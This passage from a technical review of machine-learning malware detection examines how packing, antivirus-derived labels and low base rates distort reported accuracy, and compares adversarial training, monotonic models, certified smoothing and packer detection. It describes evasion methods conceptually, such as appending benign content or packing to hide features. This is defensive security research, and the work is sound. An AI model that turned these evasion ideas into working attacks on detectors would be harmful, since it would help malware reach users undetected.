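| Features | Even families: cross-validation | Even families: unseen families | Uneven families: cross-validation | Uneven families: unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% | 96.0% | 65.3% |
| Dynamic | 92.9% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Both | 94.8% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 63.7% |

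Static features did best in cross-validation but worse than dynamic ones on unseen families. With static features, training on the set with uneven family sizes gave slightly higher cross-validation scores than training on the even sets, but the detector then missed more than a third of the malware from unseen families. The uneven set had 4,821 malicious files and 16,611 benign ones, while the even sets were balanced between the two. Some of the drop in detection may therefore come from having less malware to learn from, not from the uneven family sizes.

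The number of training families had a similar hidden effect. With static features, the forest recognised 55.6% of the malware from unseen families when trained on 70 families and 81.5% when trained on all 670. The cross-validated F1 score stayed at about 0.96 throughout, so researchers could not have seen from it that they needed more families.

Dambra and colleagues did not split their data by time, because 100 files per family would have left too few for each period. They tested on unseen families instead. That test contains only malware, so it cannot show whether false alarms rise as legitimate software changes.

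Dambra and colleagues recognised packers or similar protection tools in 22% of the malware, and the correlation between a family's packing rate and the accuracy of static detection was 0.015. They conclude that common packers do little harm to static classifiers. But a classifier could also catch packed malware by treating packing as a sign of malice. It would misclassify packed benign files instead, and the correlation leaves those out. Dambra and colleagues had also removed any benign file that more than three VirusTotal engines flagged, which probably discarded many packed ones.

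The 22% figure is a lower bound. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, tested such tools on files they had unpacked and found that the tools recognised, on average, only 63.6% of packed files. At that rate, a measured 22% would correspond to an actual figure of about 35%.

### Labels from antivirus products

Most research groups cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they take labels from VirusTotal. A typical rule, which Pendlebury and colleagues used, treats a file as malicious if at least four engines flag it and benign if none do, and discards the rest. *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) describes antivirus labels as still the standard for most research datasets. The rule assumes that several engines are unlikely to make the same mistake, but packing undermines this assumption.

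Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them, or 92%. In a 2013 experiment they cite, Lakshman Nataraj packed 16,663 harmless Windows programs with four packers. For three of the packers, 96.7% of the files triggered at least ten detections.

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues ran a larger test on six engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, used machine learning on static features alone. For each of ten packers, including an encrypting packer of their own, they submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files. Each range in the table runs from the lowest rate for any packer to the highest.

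| Engine | Packed benign files flagged | Packed malicious files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78–82% | 78–82% |
| 2 | 67–73% | 69–72% |
| 3 | 75–82% | 75–81% |
| 4 | 83–88% | 83–88% |
| 5 | 67–90% | 66–91% |
| 6 | 85–92% | 85–91% |

In all 60 pairs of engine and packer, the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. For these files, an alarm carried almost no information about whether the program inside was harmful. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines were detecting packing. The close match is surprising because their own random forest, trained on a balanced mix of packers, could tell harmful packed files from harmless ones with an error rate of about 12%.

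The engines have changed since 2019, and newer tests on packed benign files are hard to find. The best recent hint comes from Soi and colleagues, who found that more engines flagged their toy Android spyware after ordinary obfuscation, but their test included no harmless apps.

### How wrong labels return as training data

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 benign programs, half of them packed, and the engines flag 92% of the packed ones, as they did with Themida. The usual rule labels those 4,600 harmless programs as malware. That leaves 5,400 files in the benign class, of which only 400, or 7%, are packed. A classifier trained on these labels will associate packing with malware, even though half of the benign programs collected were packed. Other packers may trigger fewer alarms than Themida, so 92% is probably too high for a real mixture of packers.

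Discarding the disputed files instead of labelling them malicious leaves the same 5,400 benign files. Arp and colleagues give a related warning that removing files with uncertain labels from test data makes the test unrepresentative. Aghakhani and colleagues' dataset may have the same flaw, because they discarded 4,113 files on which their sources disagreed.

An ordinary test will not reveal the error, because the test labels come from the same engines. When the new classifier flags a harmless packed program, the test counts this as a correct detection. If a vendor then adds the classifier to VirusTotal, its verdicts help label the next dataset, a cycle that Aghakhani and colleagues call an "endless loop".

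The threshold also affects how difficult the test is. In AndroZoo, a large public archive of Android apps, requiring four detections excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags. Chow and colleagues rebuilt a dataset with a threshold of two detections instead of 15. The best detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and its AUT for the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. Malware that many engines already recognise seems to be easier for a new classifier to detect too.

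Labels also change over time. *Maat* (2020) argues that no fixed threshold will stay accurate, because VirusTotal keeps changing which engines it runs. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that the accuracy of threshold rules shifted between July and November 2019, partly because VirusTotal had dropped engines that had correctly flagged two apps. Earlier work that Pendlebury and colleagues cite found that verdicts settle after about a year. The newest files, which are the most useful for a time-ordered test, therefore have the least reliable labels.

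### When malware is rare

Even a detector with correct labels and accurately measured error rates can raise mostly false alarms in use, because most files it scans are harmless. Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 95 of the malicious files and also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

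The share of alarms that are right is the precision,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of files that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. With $d$ at 95%, it varies as follows.

| Malicious files | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all files | 99% | 99.9% |
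| 1 for every 9 benign | 91% | 99% |
| 1 for every 55 benign | 63% | 95% |
| 1 for every 999 benign | 9% | 49% |

The ratio of 1 to 9 is Pendlebury and colleagues' estimate for Android. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization* tests ratios including 1 to 55, citing a study that considered this ratio close to reports from company computers. Pendlebury and colleagues note that malware is the majority in other settings, such as the web addresses involved in software downloads. Researchers therefore have to choose the ratio for the setting they have in mind.

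Packing makes the problem worse if the false positive rate was measured without packed benign files. In the example with 100 malicious files, suppose a tenth of the benign files are packed and the detector flags 23.4% of the packed ones, the rate Aghakhani and colleagues measured for a random forest trained without packed benign files. False alarms rise from 999 to about 3,240, and only about 3% of all alarms are correct.

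### Tests that would expose the failure

To test whether a detector relies on packing, researchers need packed benign files whose labels do not depend on antivirus verdicts. They can install software from known publishers, pack it with tools that legitimate companies use, and report the false positive rate separately for packed and unpacked files. They should also pack malware with the same tools, because a detector that flags similar shares of the packed malware and the packed benign files, as the six engines did, is responding to the packer. The test should also include benign files packed by their own publishers, because results on laboratory files have not carried over reliably to files from real computers.

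Withholding a packer from training shows whether the detector can handle an unfamiliar one. One withheld packer is not enough, because the false positive rate in such tests has ranged from about 5% to 83% depending on the packer. All packed versions of a program must go in either the training set or the test set, not both. It is also safer for researchers to pack the files themselves. Zhong and colleagues found that identification tools named the right packer for only 44.8% of files on average, so files from a supposedly withheld packer could remain in the training data under another name.

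A time-ordered split also tests a detector on changes that a laboratory cannot create, such as new families, custom packers and new versions of legitimate software. Researchers should repeat the split with several starting dates and run a random split for comparison. If they wait about a year before labelling the test files, fewer labels will change later.

Each of these tests should use a threshold set in advance for a low false positive rate, on files older than the test files. Choosing the threshold afterwards gives the detector an advantage it will not have in use. Measuring a low rate also requires a large benign test set. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign files produce ten false alarms on average, but the count can easily range from 4 to 17 by chance. The 303,000 benign test files in EMBER2024 would produce about 300, with a likely range of 270 to 340. Packed benign files need a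 similarly large sample of their own. The 12,647 in the wild dataset of Aghakhani and colleagues would produce only about 13 false alarms at that rate.

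## Can training and model design make static detectors more robust?

Training and model design can make static detectors much harder to evade, but each defence covers only certain kinds or sizes of change. Training on altered files protects mainly against similar alterations. Monotonic models prevent attackers from evading detection by adding content, and certified models guarantee that changes up to a fixed size won't alter the verdict. None of these defences recovers the content that a packer hides.

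### Packed files of both classes

The simplest defence is augmentation, or adding altered copies of files to the training set. Engineers pack benign and malicious programs with the same tools, so that the marks a packer leaves no longer distinguish the two classes. In laboratory experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues, training on packed benign files sharply cut false alarms on packed software. If the packed copies are added to the unpacked files rather than replacing them, the main drawback is the extra computing and storage, since every program needs a copy for each packer.

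Augmentation removes one shortcut but leaves other weaknesses. Even a random forest trained on several packers can fail on a new one, and extra packed copies give it nothing to learn from when the packer encrypts the whole program. Balancing the packers in the training data also did not stop malware with added content from evading the forest.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses altered files designed to fool the model itself. During training, an attack modifies malicious files until the current model misjudges them, and the model then learns from these files with their correct labels. In mathematical terms, training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

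$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y_i\big)$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions of file $x_i$ that the attack can produce, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $L$ measures the error of the model $f_\theta$. The attack searches for the version of each file that gives the largest error, and training adjusts the model to classify that version correctly.

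For networks that read raw bytes, finding adversarial examples is slow because every altered file must still work. Lucas, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, saved time by training on weaker versions of the attacks. In the best case, this cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Even so, producing the training examples for a single model could take nearly a year of computing.

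*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that training files must run, because a network can learn from any sequence of bytes. Its method, GreedyBlock, finds up to five blocks of bytes that most affect the network's classification and overwrites them with values that push it toward the wrong answer. It alters benign files too, so that the network does not learn to treat alteration as a sign of malware. The method also uses dropout, which randomly blanks out some of the network's inputs during training to discourage reliance on a few bytes.

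They tested MalConv against three classes of attack: replacing instructions with equivalent ones, moving blocks of code elsewhere in the file, and appending bytes that never run. For the last two, the table shows results when the attack may change or add bytes totalling up to 5% of the file's size. The detection rates are for unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Training | Success of instruction replacement | Success of moved code | Success of appended bytes | Malware caught, no attack | Computing time |
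|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Against instruction replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Against moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Against appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| Against all three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training against instruction replacement barely affected the success of appended bytes, because the model learns only from changes in $A(x)$. Seeing thousands of rewritten code sections can teach a network to rely less on exact instruction patterns, but not to stop treating benign-looking data at the end of a file as evidence that the file is benign. Some protection carries over when attacks resemble each other. The attack that moves code fills the gaps it leaves with instructions that do nothing, chosen to mislead the network, so training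 against it also helped somewhat against appended bytes. GreedyBlock's misleading blocks can appear anywhere in a file, which probably explains why training against it helped against all three attacks.

Training can also make an attack fail without making the model much safer. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) cites a finding that adversarially trained models resisted attackers with full access to the model but remained vulnerable to attackers without it. One likely reason is that training distorted the gradients that full-access attacks follow without removing the model's weaknesses.

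GreedyBlock's figures probably overstate robustness somewhat. The researchers trained 375 models, chose the most robust one using 100 malicious files, and reported its results on those same files. With 100 files, a measured attack success rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 26%. The attacks could add at most 5% to a file's size, while GAMMA can add megabytes of content from benign programs. The researchers also assume that each file has been unpacked before the network reads it.

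Adversarial training can also have side effects. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that in earlier work on PDF malware, retraining on adversarial files sharply raised false positives. The 2019 study of malware defences also cites an experiment in which a network became more vulnerable after training on more than 100 adversarial examples. Ponte and colleagues left adversarially trained models out of EXE-Bench because even the fastest published method had taken 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and because parts of the attack code were unavailable.

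### Models that added content cannot fool

A monotonic detector rules out a whole class of attack without having to see examples of it. Its defining property is that adding a feature can never lower the malice score. If $x \le x'$ means that every feature in $x'$ is at least as large as in $x$, then a monotonic detector $f$ satisfies

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

If a linear model has no negative weights, a larger feature value never lowers its score. In boosted trees, the training algorithm ensures this by limiting the values in each branch.

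The password thief from the first section illustrates the effect. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 1.4 to importing a function that decrypts stored data, 0.9 to importing a networking function and 0.8 to a suspicious string. The model adds a constant of −2 and flags any file that scores above zero.

| File | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original password thief | 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.1 | Malicious |
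| With 1,000 strings from benign programs added | 1.1 + 0 = 1.1 | Malicious |
| Packed, with only the networking import visible | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 | Benign |
| Packed, if the model also gives packing a weight of 1.3 | 0.9 + 1.3 − 2 = 0.2 | Malicious |
| Legitimate packed program with the same import, same model | 0.9 + 1.3 − 2 = 0.2 | Malicious |

The added strings have no effect because their weights cannot be negative. Packing succeeds because it removes evidence, and the definition covers only changes that add evidence. Giving packing itself a positive weight catches the packed malware but also flags the legitimate program.

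Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built such a detector from boosted trees and data on 1.1 million programs. They first selected the features that an attacker could easily change in at most one direction. An attacker can easily make malware import extra functions, for example, but removing an import may break it. They reversed the feature for digital signatures, so that it records the absence of a trusted signer, because an attacker can easily remove a signature but not obtain a trusted one. They also merged all packers into one "uses a packer" feature, since attackers can easily switch between them. About 100,000 of 200,000 features remained.

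On files newer than the training data, averaged over five dates, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary model using all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues describe this loss of about 13 percentage points as the trade-off for security.

Running the ordinary and monotonic models together, and flagging a file if either did, recovered most of the lost detection. Each model was allowed part of the permitted false alarms. Over the same five dates, the pair caught an average of 75% of malware at a combined false positive rate of about 1%. Within the pair, the monotonic model alone caught 56%, and an attacker who only adds features cannot reduce that share. This is better than replacing the ordinary model, because detection falls only under attack.

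This detector provides limited evidence about static analysis for two reasons. Many of its features come from running programs in a sandbox, including the files they open and the libraries they load, so packing hides less from it than from a purely static model. Its trees also used "uses a packer" more often than any other feature except a reputation score. Because of the constraint, this feature can only make packed benign software look more suspicious, and the researchers do not report false positives for packed files separately.

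Microsoft, crediting Incer and colleagues, also explains that attackers must remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model.

### Neural networks without negative weights

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to models that read raw bytes by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. They trained MalConv and a byte n-gram model on two million files, with and without this restriction, and let an attacker with full knowledge of each model append content to malicious files.

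| Model | Accuracy without attack | Malware caught without attack | Evasion rate with added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, ordinary | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| N-grams, ordinary | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| N-grams, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

The restriction lowered accuracy by four or five percentage points, almost entirely because the detector missed more malware. It classified files that showed few signs of malice as benign by default.

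MalConv's 0.6% should have been zero, and the difference comes from padding. The network reads inputs of a fixed length, so it fills the space after a short file with a special padding symbol. Malware in the training data tended to be smaller than benign software, and the network learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. Appending content replaced some of the padding and so removed a feature, which shows that adding bytes to a file does not always add features. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding symbol to carry no information.

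Later work disputes how well the defence holds. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites several studies in which malware evaded a non-negative MalConv by appending content. A likely explanation is that the network ended with softmax, a function that compares separate scores for "malicious" and "benign". Fleshman and colleagues warned against this design, in which added content can raise the benign score even when no weight is negative. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, report that the non-negative MalConv supplied for a public evasion competition had this flaw. They could not reproduce the original results and left the model out of their comparison.

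*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) describes looser versions of the restriction, intended to regain accuracy. Any negative weight they allow could let added content lower a file's malware score, so they lose the absolute guarantee against this.

### Detectors that are robust by design

A monotonic detector's robustness depends on how well its designers judge which features an attacker can lower. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, built a general theory around this judgement and tried to learn part of the judgement from data.

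Robustness depends on the threat model, which is the set of transformations an attacker can apply to a program without breaking it. A detector is robust if no sequence of these transformations can change its verdict from malicious to benign. The size of the change does not matter, because it need not escape human notice and a much larger program can still steal passwords.

If no transformation can lower any feature, a monotonic classifier on those features is robust. They also argue the reverse, that every robust detector amounts to a conversion of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. Their proof has a small gap because it assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, while their definition requires only that its verdict never flips. Using the verdict itself as the converted feature closes the gap, but it also shows that the result has little practical use, since it guarantees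 that a suitable conversion exists whenever a good robust detector does but doesn't help to find it.

The theory does explain why standard features are fragile. EMBER's features include histograms, which record proportions. An attacker can lower these features by adding text to a file, which reduces the share of every byte value that the text does not contain. Gimenez and colleagues therefore hand-picked 40 features that they considered hard to lower without the program's source code, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a signature.

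Their second approach, ERDALT, learns the conversion from examples of attacks. For each example, it records the change in the features as a vector $\delta$. A first layer $W$ computes weighted sums of the features, and training pushes it to satisfy

$$W\delta \ge 0 \quad \text{for every recorded change } \delta$$

A monotonic network then classifies the sums. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one function with a call to an equivalent one. The count of the old function falls by one and the count of the new one rises by one. Neither count is robust alone, but their sum stays the same, so the layer can use it. Because the layer is linear, the effects of several transformations add up, and no sequence of them can lower its output.

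The proof requires the set of changes to be finite and fully known during training. It also assumes that a transformation changes the features by the same amount in every program. Features measured as proportions break this assumption, since 300 kilobytes of padding shifts a small file's histogram much more than a large one's. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and reserve "certifiable" for the hand-picked features combined with a monotonic model.

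The researchers trained the detectors on 12,000 benign files and 12,000 malicious files from 120 families, then tested them on 4,611 benign files and 55,000 malicious files from 550 other families. The defences that learn from attacks had 1,033 adversarial examples to learn from. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 detected malicious files and counted the files that were still detected after every attack. The AUC measures how well each detector ranks malware above benign files.

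| Features and defence | Model | AUC | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, no defence | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| EMBER, no defence | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER, no defence | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
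| EMBER without features that attacks had lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| EMBER without features that attacks had lowered | Monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| EMBER, adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | about 95% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

Boosted trees on EMBER's unsuitable features resisted slightly fewer attacks with the monotonic constraint than without it. On the hand-picked features, the constraint provided a guarantee but cut the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%. An ordinary random forest on the same features missed only three of the 200 files, and Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise, although it has no such guarantee.

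ERDALT needs both of its parts, a learned layer and a monotonic constraint. On EMBER, a plain neural network resisted attacks on 82.0% of files. Adding only the learned layer raised this to 91.0%, adding only the monotonic constraint lowered it to 71.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.0%. However, ERDALT did worse than simply discarding every feature whose value the example attacks had lowered, and a random forest could use the remaining features.

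These tests were fairly mild. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file. The example attacks also seem to come from the same software package as the test attacks, so the results do not show how the learned defences would handle a new kind of attack. The results include the AUC but no detection rate at a low false positive rate, which an antivirus vendor would need to know.

The larger omission is packing. The certificate assumes that an attacker without source code cannot easily reduce the number of visible imports, but the packer UPX is free, needs no source code and leaves one imported function for each library. A packed program therefore falls outside the threat model, so the 100% in the table does not apply to it.

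### Certificates from randomly deleted bytes

Monotonic models guarantee a verdict against certain kinds of change of any size, while certified smoothing guarantees it against any kind of change up to a certain size. For example, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy at random with probability $p$, classifies all the copies and takes the majority vote as the verdict.

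The guarantee comes from the chance that the deletions wipe out the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, a random copy has lost all of them, and the altered bytes cannot affect its classification. At worst, every other copy changes its vote. If a share $\mu$ of the original file's copies were classified as malicious, the share for the altered file is therefore at least $\mu - (1 - p^r)$. The verdict holds as long as this is at least one half, which gives a certified limit of

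$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(3/2 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues prove that this limit also holds for any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. They estimate $\mu$ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

With $p$ = 99.5%, even a unanimous vote certifies only 138 bytes. Larger certificates require more deletion, which leaves the network with less input. These results are for MalConv on one of the two datasets.

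| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

MalConv still classified most files correctly after 99.5% of their bytes were deleted, but 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in this dataset. On the other dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. Requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file raised the median limit for malware to as much as 582 bytes without lowering overall accuracy, but it weakened the guarantee for benign files. This trade is sensible because attackers rarely want a benign file flagged.

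Huang and colleagues also tested masking, which replaces chosen bytes with a placeholder. Masking keeps every byte in its original position, so its certificate covers bytes an attacker replaces but not insertions or deletions. Random deletion covered more kinds of change, and it had higher certified accuracy at every size of change they compared when both methods deleted or masked the same share of bytes.

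Guarantees of a hundred or so bytes still have some value. Huang and colleagues ran a set of industry detection rules on a sample of programs and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so very small edits can defeat most such rules. The model using random deletion also resisted four of six published attacks better than the undefended model, even though most of the attacks made changes well beyond the certified limit.

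### Voting over chunks

A defender can certify robustness to thousands of changed bytes by dividing the file instead of thinning it out. Gibert and colleagues train a network on short stretches of files. To scan a new file, they cut it into chunks of equal length, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. An attacker who replaces bytes in a few chunks can change only those chunks' votes.

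Suppose a file has 12 chunks and 9 of them vote malicious. If replaced bytes touch 2 chunks, at worst both switch from malicious to benign, which leaves a vote of 7 to 5. The verdict holds whatever the attacker wrote there. Touching 3 chunks can produce a tie, which still counts as malicious, and touching 4 can reverse the result. In general, a block of $s$ replaced bytes can overlap at most $\Delta = \lceil s/z \rceil + 1$ chunks of length $z$, and the verdict is safe if

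$$n_{\text{mal}} \ge n_{\text{ben}} + 2\Delta$$

where $n_{\text{mal}}$ and $n_{\text{ben}}$ are the numbers of malicious and benign votes. The factor of two is there because each switched chunk takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

This reasoning fails when bytes are inserted. A single byte inserted near the start shifts everything after it by one position, so every later chunk changes slightly and could change its vote. Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding the headers and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks before they cut the file, so that content inserted in one section leaves the chunks of the others unchanged. The inserted material adds new votes, which might all be benign, but the original votes remain. In the example, 5 new benign chunks give 9 malicious votes to 8 benign and the verdict holds, while 7 give 9 to 10 and reverse it.

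For insertions, the researchers therefore require a margin of only $\Delta$ votes. This seems to be one vote too few when the new content also spills into the last, partly filled chunk of a section, because it can then switch an existing vote as well as add new ones. The difference hardly matters for a file with hundreds of chunks, but it could invalidate the certificate of a very short file.

The experiments used files of up to one megabyte, with the newest held back for testing. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, accuracy without an attack fell only from 96.96% to 96.06%. The table gives the share of test files that were both classified correctly and certified against changes of the stated size.

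| Size of the change, relative to the file | Replaced bytes | Inserted bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | – | 43.1% |
| 100% | – | 0% |

These limits are hundreds of times larger than those from random deletion. They cannot exceed half the file for replacements or the file's own size for insertions, because at that point the attacker controls as many votes as the original content. Adding 300 kilobytes of content from benign programs to the 300-kilobyte password thief therefore voids the certificate, and GAMMA can add several megabytes.

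Gibert and colleagues also compared chunk voting with random deletion under an attack that placed 10,000 misleading bytes in unused parts of 500 malicious files. MalConv's detection rate fell from 96.8% to 95.8% with chunk voting and from 97.8% to 73.8% with random deletion. The comparison may be unfair to random deletion, because Gibert's team reports deleting each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted 90% or more. At 3%, the formula does not certify robustness to even one changed byte.

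### Is certification worth its cost?

EXE-Bench's results for certified models are discouraging. The best one came third overall, behind boosted trees on EMBER features and the uncertified version of the same network, BBDNN. Certification lowered the overall scores of MalConv and BBDNN and made BBDNN easier to evade. It did help networks that started out weak, with chunk voting raising AvastConv's overall score from 0.45 to as much as 0.67.

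Running time depends on the method. Random deletion and masking classify 100 altered copies of each file. The speed scores imply that BBDNN with random deletion takes about three seconds per file, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the original network. Calculating the certificates as well would require around 4,000 copies per file. Chunk voting with fixed chunks was slightly faster than the original network because the chunks are short. Ponte and colleagues single out this family of methods as quick to train and run, and think more research could move it up the ranking.

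The benchmark's robustness score is also a poor test of certificates. It depends mostly on large changes, most of which no certificate covers, so a detector could score badly even if every certificate it issued held. The case for certification rests on smaller changes and on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers had defeated six of the nine defences accepted for a leading 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place. New attacks could also defeat adversarial training, but they cannot invalidate a correct proof.

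However, malware authors have little reason to keep their changes small. Adding a few megabytes has almost no downside for them, and Gimenez and colleagues reject size limits for this reason. Chunk voting makes large additions especially useful, because every benign chunk counts against the malicious ones. A detector could instead flag any file with more than a set number of malicious chunks and ignore the rest. Adding sections could not lower that count, but large benign files would trigger more false alarms because they have more chunks to misclassify.

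Random deletion is hard to justify for a detector on an ordinary computer, because it takes several seconds per file and its guarantee covers changes of only about a hundred bytes. Fixed chunk voting adds little computation and is a reasonable addition where small edits are the main concern. A monotonic model running beside an ordinary one deals more directly with the easy attack of adding benign content, and its protection still works however much is added. Packing defeats all of these guarantees, because it replaces most of a program's bytes and hides its features in a single step.

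## Does detecting, unpacking or running obfuscated files solve the problem?

Detecting, unpacking and running obfuscated files each recover something that packing hides, but none of these methods solves the problem, even in combination. Robust training and certificates cannot restore content that a packer has encrypted, so antivirus products also try to recognise packed files, recover the original program, or run the file and record what it does. Recognising packed files is now fairly accurate, but it does not show whether a file is malicious. Unpacking or running a file can show that, but both take far more resources and often fail on programs built to resist analysis.

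### Recognising packed files

Packer detection is deciding whether a file is packed, while packer identification is naming the tool that packed it, so that an antivirus engine can choose a matching unpacker. Many scanners do both with signatures, which rarely raise false alarms but need updating whenever a packer changes. For example, the packing service TrickGate evaded detection for more than six years by changing continually (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*).

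The usual alternative is to flag files with high entropy. Tools use different thresholds (6.5, 7.0 or 7.4 bits) and measure different things, such as the whole file, each section or a sliding window. Li and colleagues found that measuring section by section could produce about nine times as many false alarms. Entropy also depends only on how often each byte value occurs, so scrambled code can have the same entropy as the original.

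Pack-ALM detects packed files with a language model for machine instructions. Software first reads a file's contents as if they were all code. Real code gives sensible sequences of instructions, while packed data gives sequences that no compiler would write, such as ones that refer to memory outside the program. The model learned what ordinary programs look like from 236 million instructions in 4,207 unpacked files, then trained on 40 million more to tell code, ordinary data and packed data apart. A simpler classifier combines the model's results for the parts of a file into one verdict.

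No packer in the training files appeared in the test files. The table compares Pack-ALM with two signature tools (Detect It Easy and PackGenome), an entropy rule, and PackHero, a tool that identifies packers.

| Detector | Unpacked programs wrongly flagged | Files from standard packers detected | Low-entropy packed malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.3% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Detect It Easy | 0% | 87.6% | 1.0% |
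| PackGenome | 0% | 69.0% | 3.5% |
| PackHero | 52.9% | 63.1% | 63.9% |
| Entropy of 7 or more | 17.3% | 76.4% | 0.03% |

The signature tools missed files from packers for which they had no rule. The entropy rule's 0.03% is expected, because the last column contains only malware collected for its low entropy. Pack-ALM's low false alarm rate may be somewhat higher on programs from other sources, since the unpacked test programs came from SourceForge, a download site that also supplied some of its training programs. Pack-ALM is also slower than a signature scan. At its reported speed, it would take about a second on a powerful graphics card to check a program of average size in its training data, not counting the time to prepare the file.

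PackHero did badly in this comparison partly because Di Gennaro, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) designed it to identify a packer from a few examples of its output, not to detect packing. The tool extracts a graph of the function calls in the restoring routine, then uses a neural network to compare it with stored graphs from known packers. On the nine packers in Aghakhani and colleagues' laboratory dataset, it reached an average F1 score of 93.7% with ten examples per packer and 98.3% with 100. Their random forest had done better on the same packers, but with about 12,000 examples of each.

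PackHero recognised 16 of 19 packer versions in a separate collection, although it had examples of only one version of each packer. It failed completely on the other three, identifying none of the five configurations of one PELock version, for example. Di Gennaro and colleagues also found many false alarms on unpacked files in early tests and left packing detection for future work.

Alkhateeb, Ghorbani and Habibi Lashkari (2025), in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations*, detected packed files by converting programs to greyscale images. On a balanced collection of 18,840 programs, their best network was 96.5% accurate, wrongly flagging 2.2% of unpacked files and missing 4.8% of packed ones. A random forest that used 24 measurements of image texture reached 94.8%. The packed files used for training and testing came from the same packers.

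### Why a packed file is not necessarily malicious

Alkhateeb and colleagues included both benign and malicious programs among their packed files so that their detector would learn to recognise packing rather than malice. Of their 9,420 packed files, 4,531 were malicious, so even a file correctly identified as packed was about as likely to be benign as malicious in this dataset.

Outside such a collection, the value of the verdict depends on how much more common packing is in malware than in legitimate software. A perfect packer detector multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by

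$$\frac{\text{share of malware that is packed}}{\text{share of benign files that are packed}}$$

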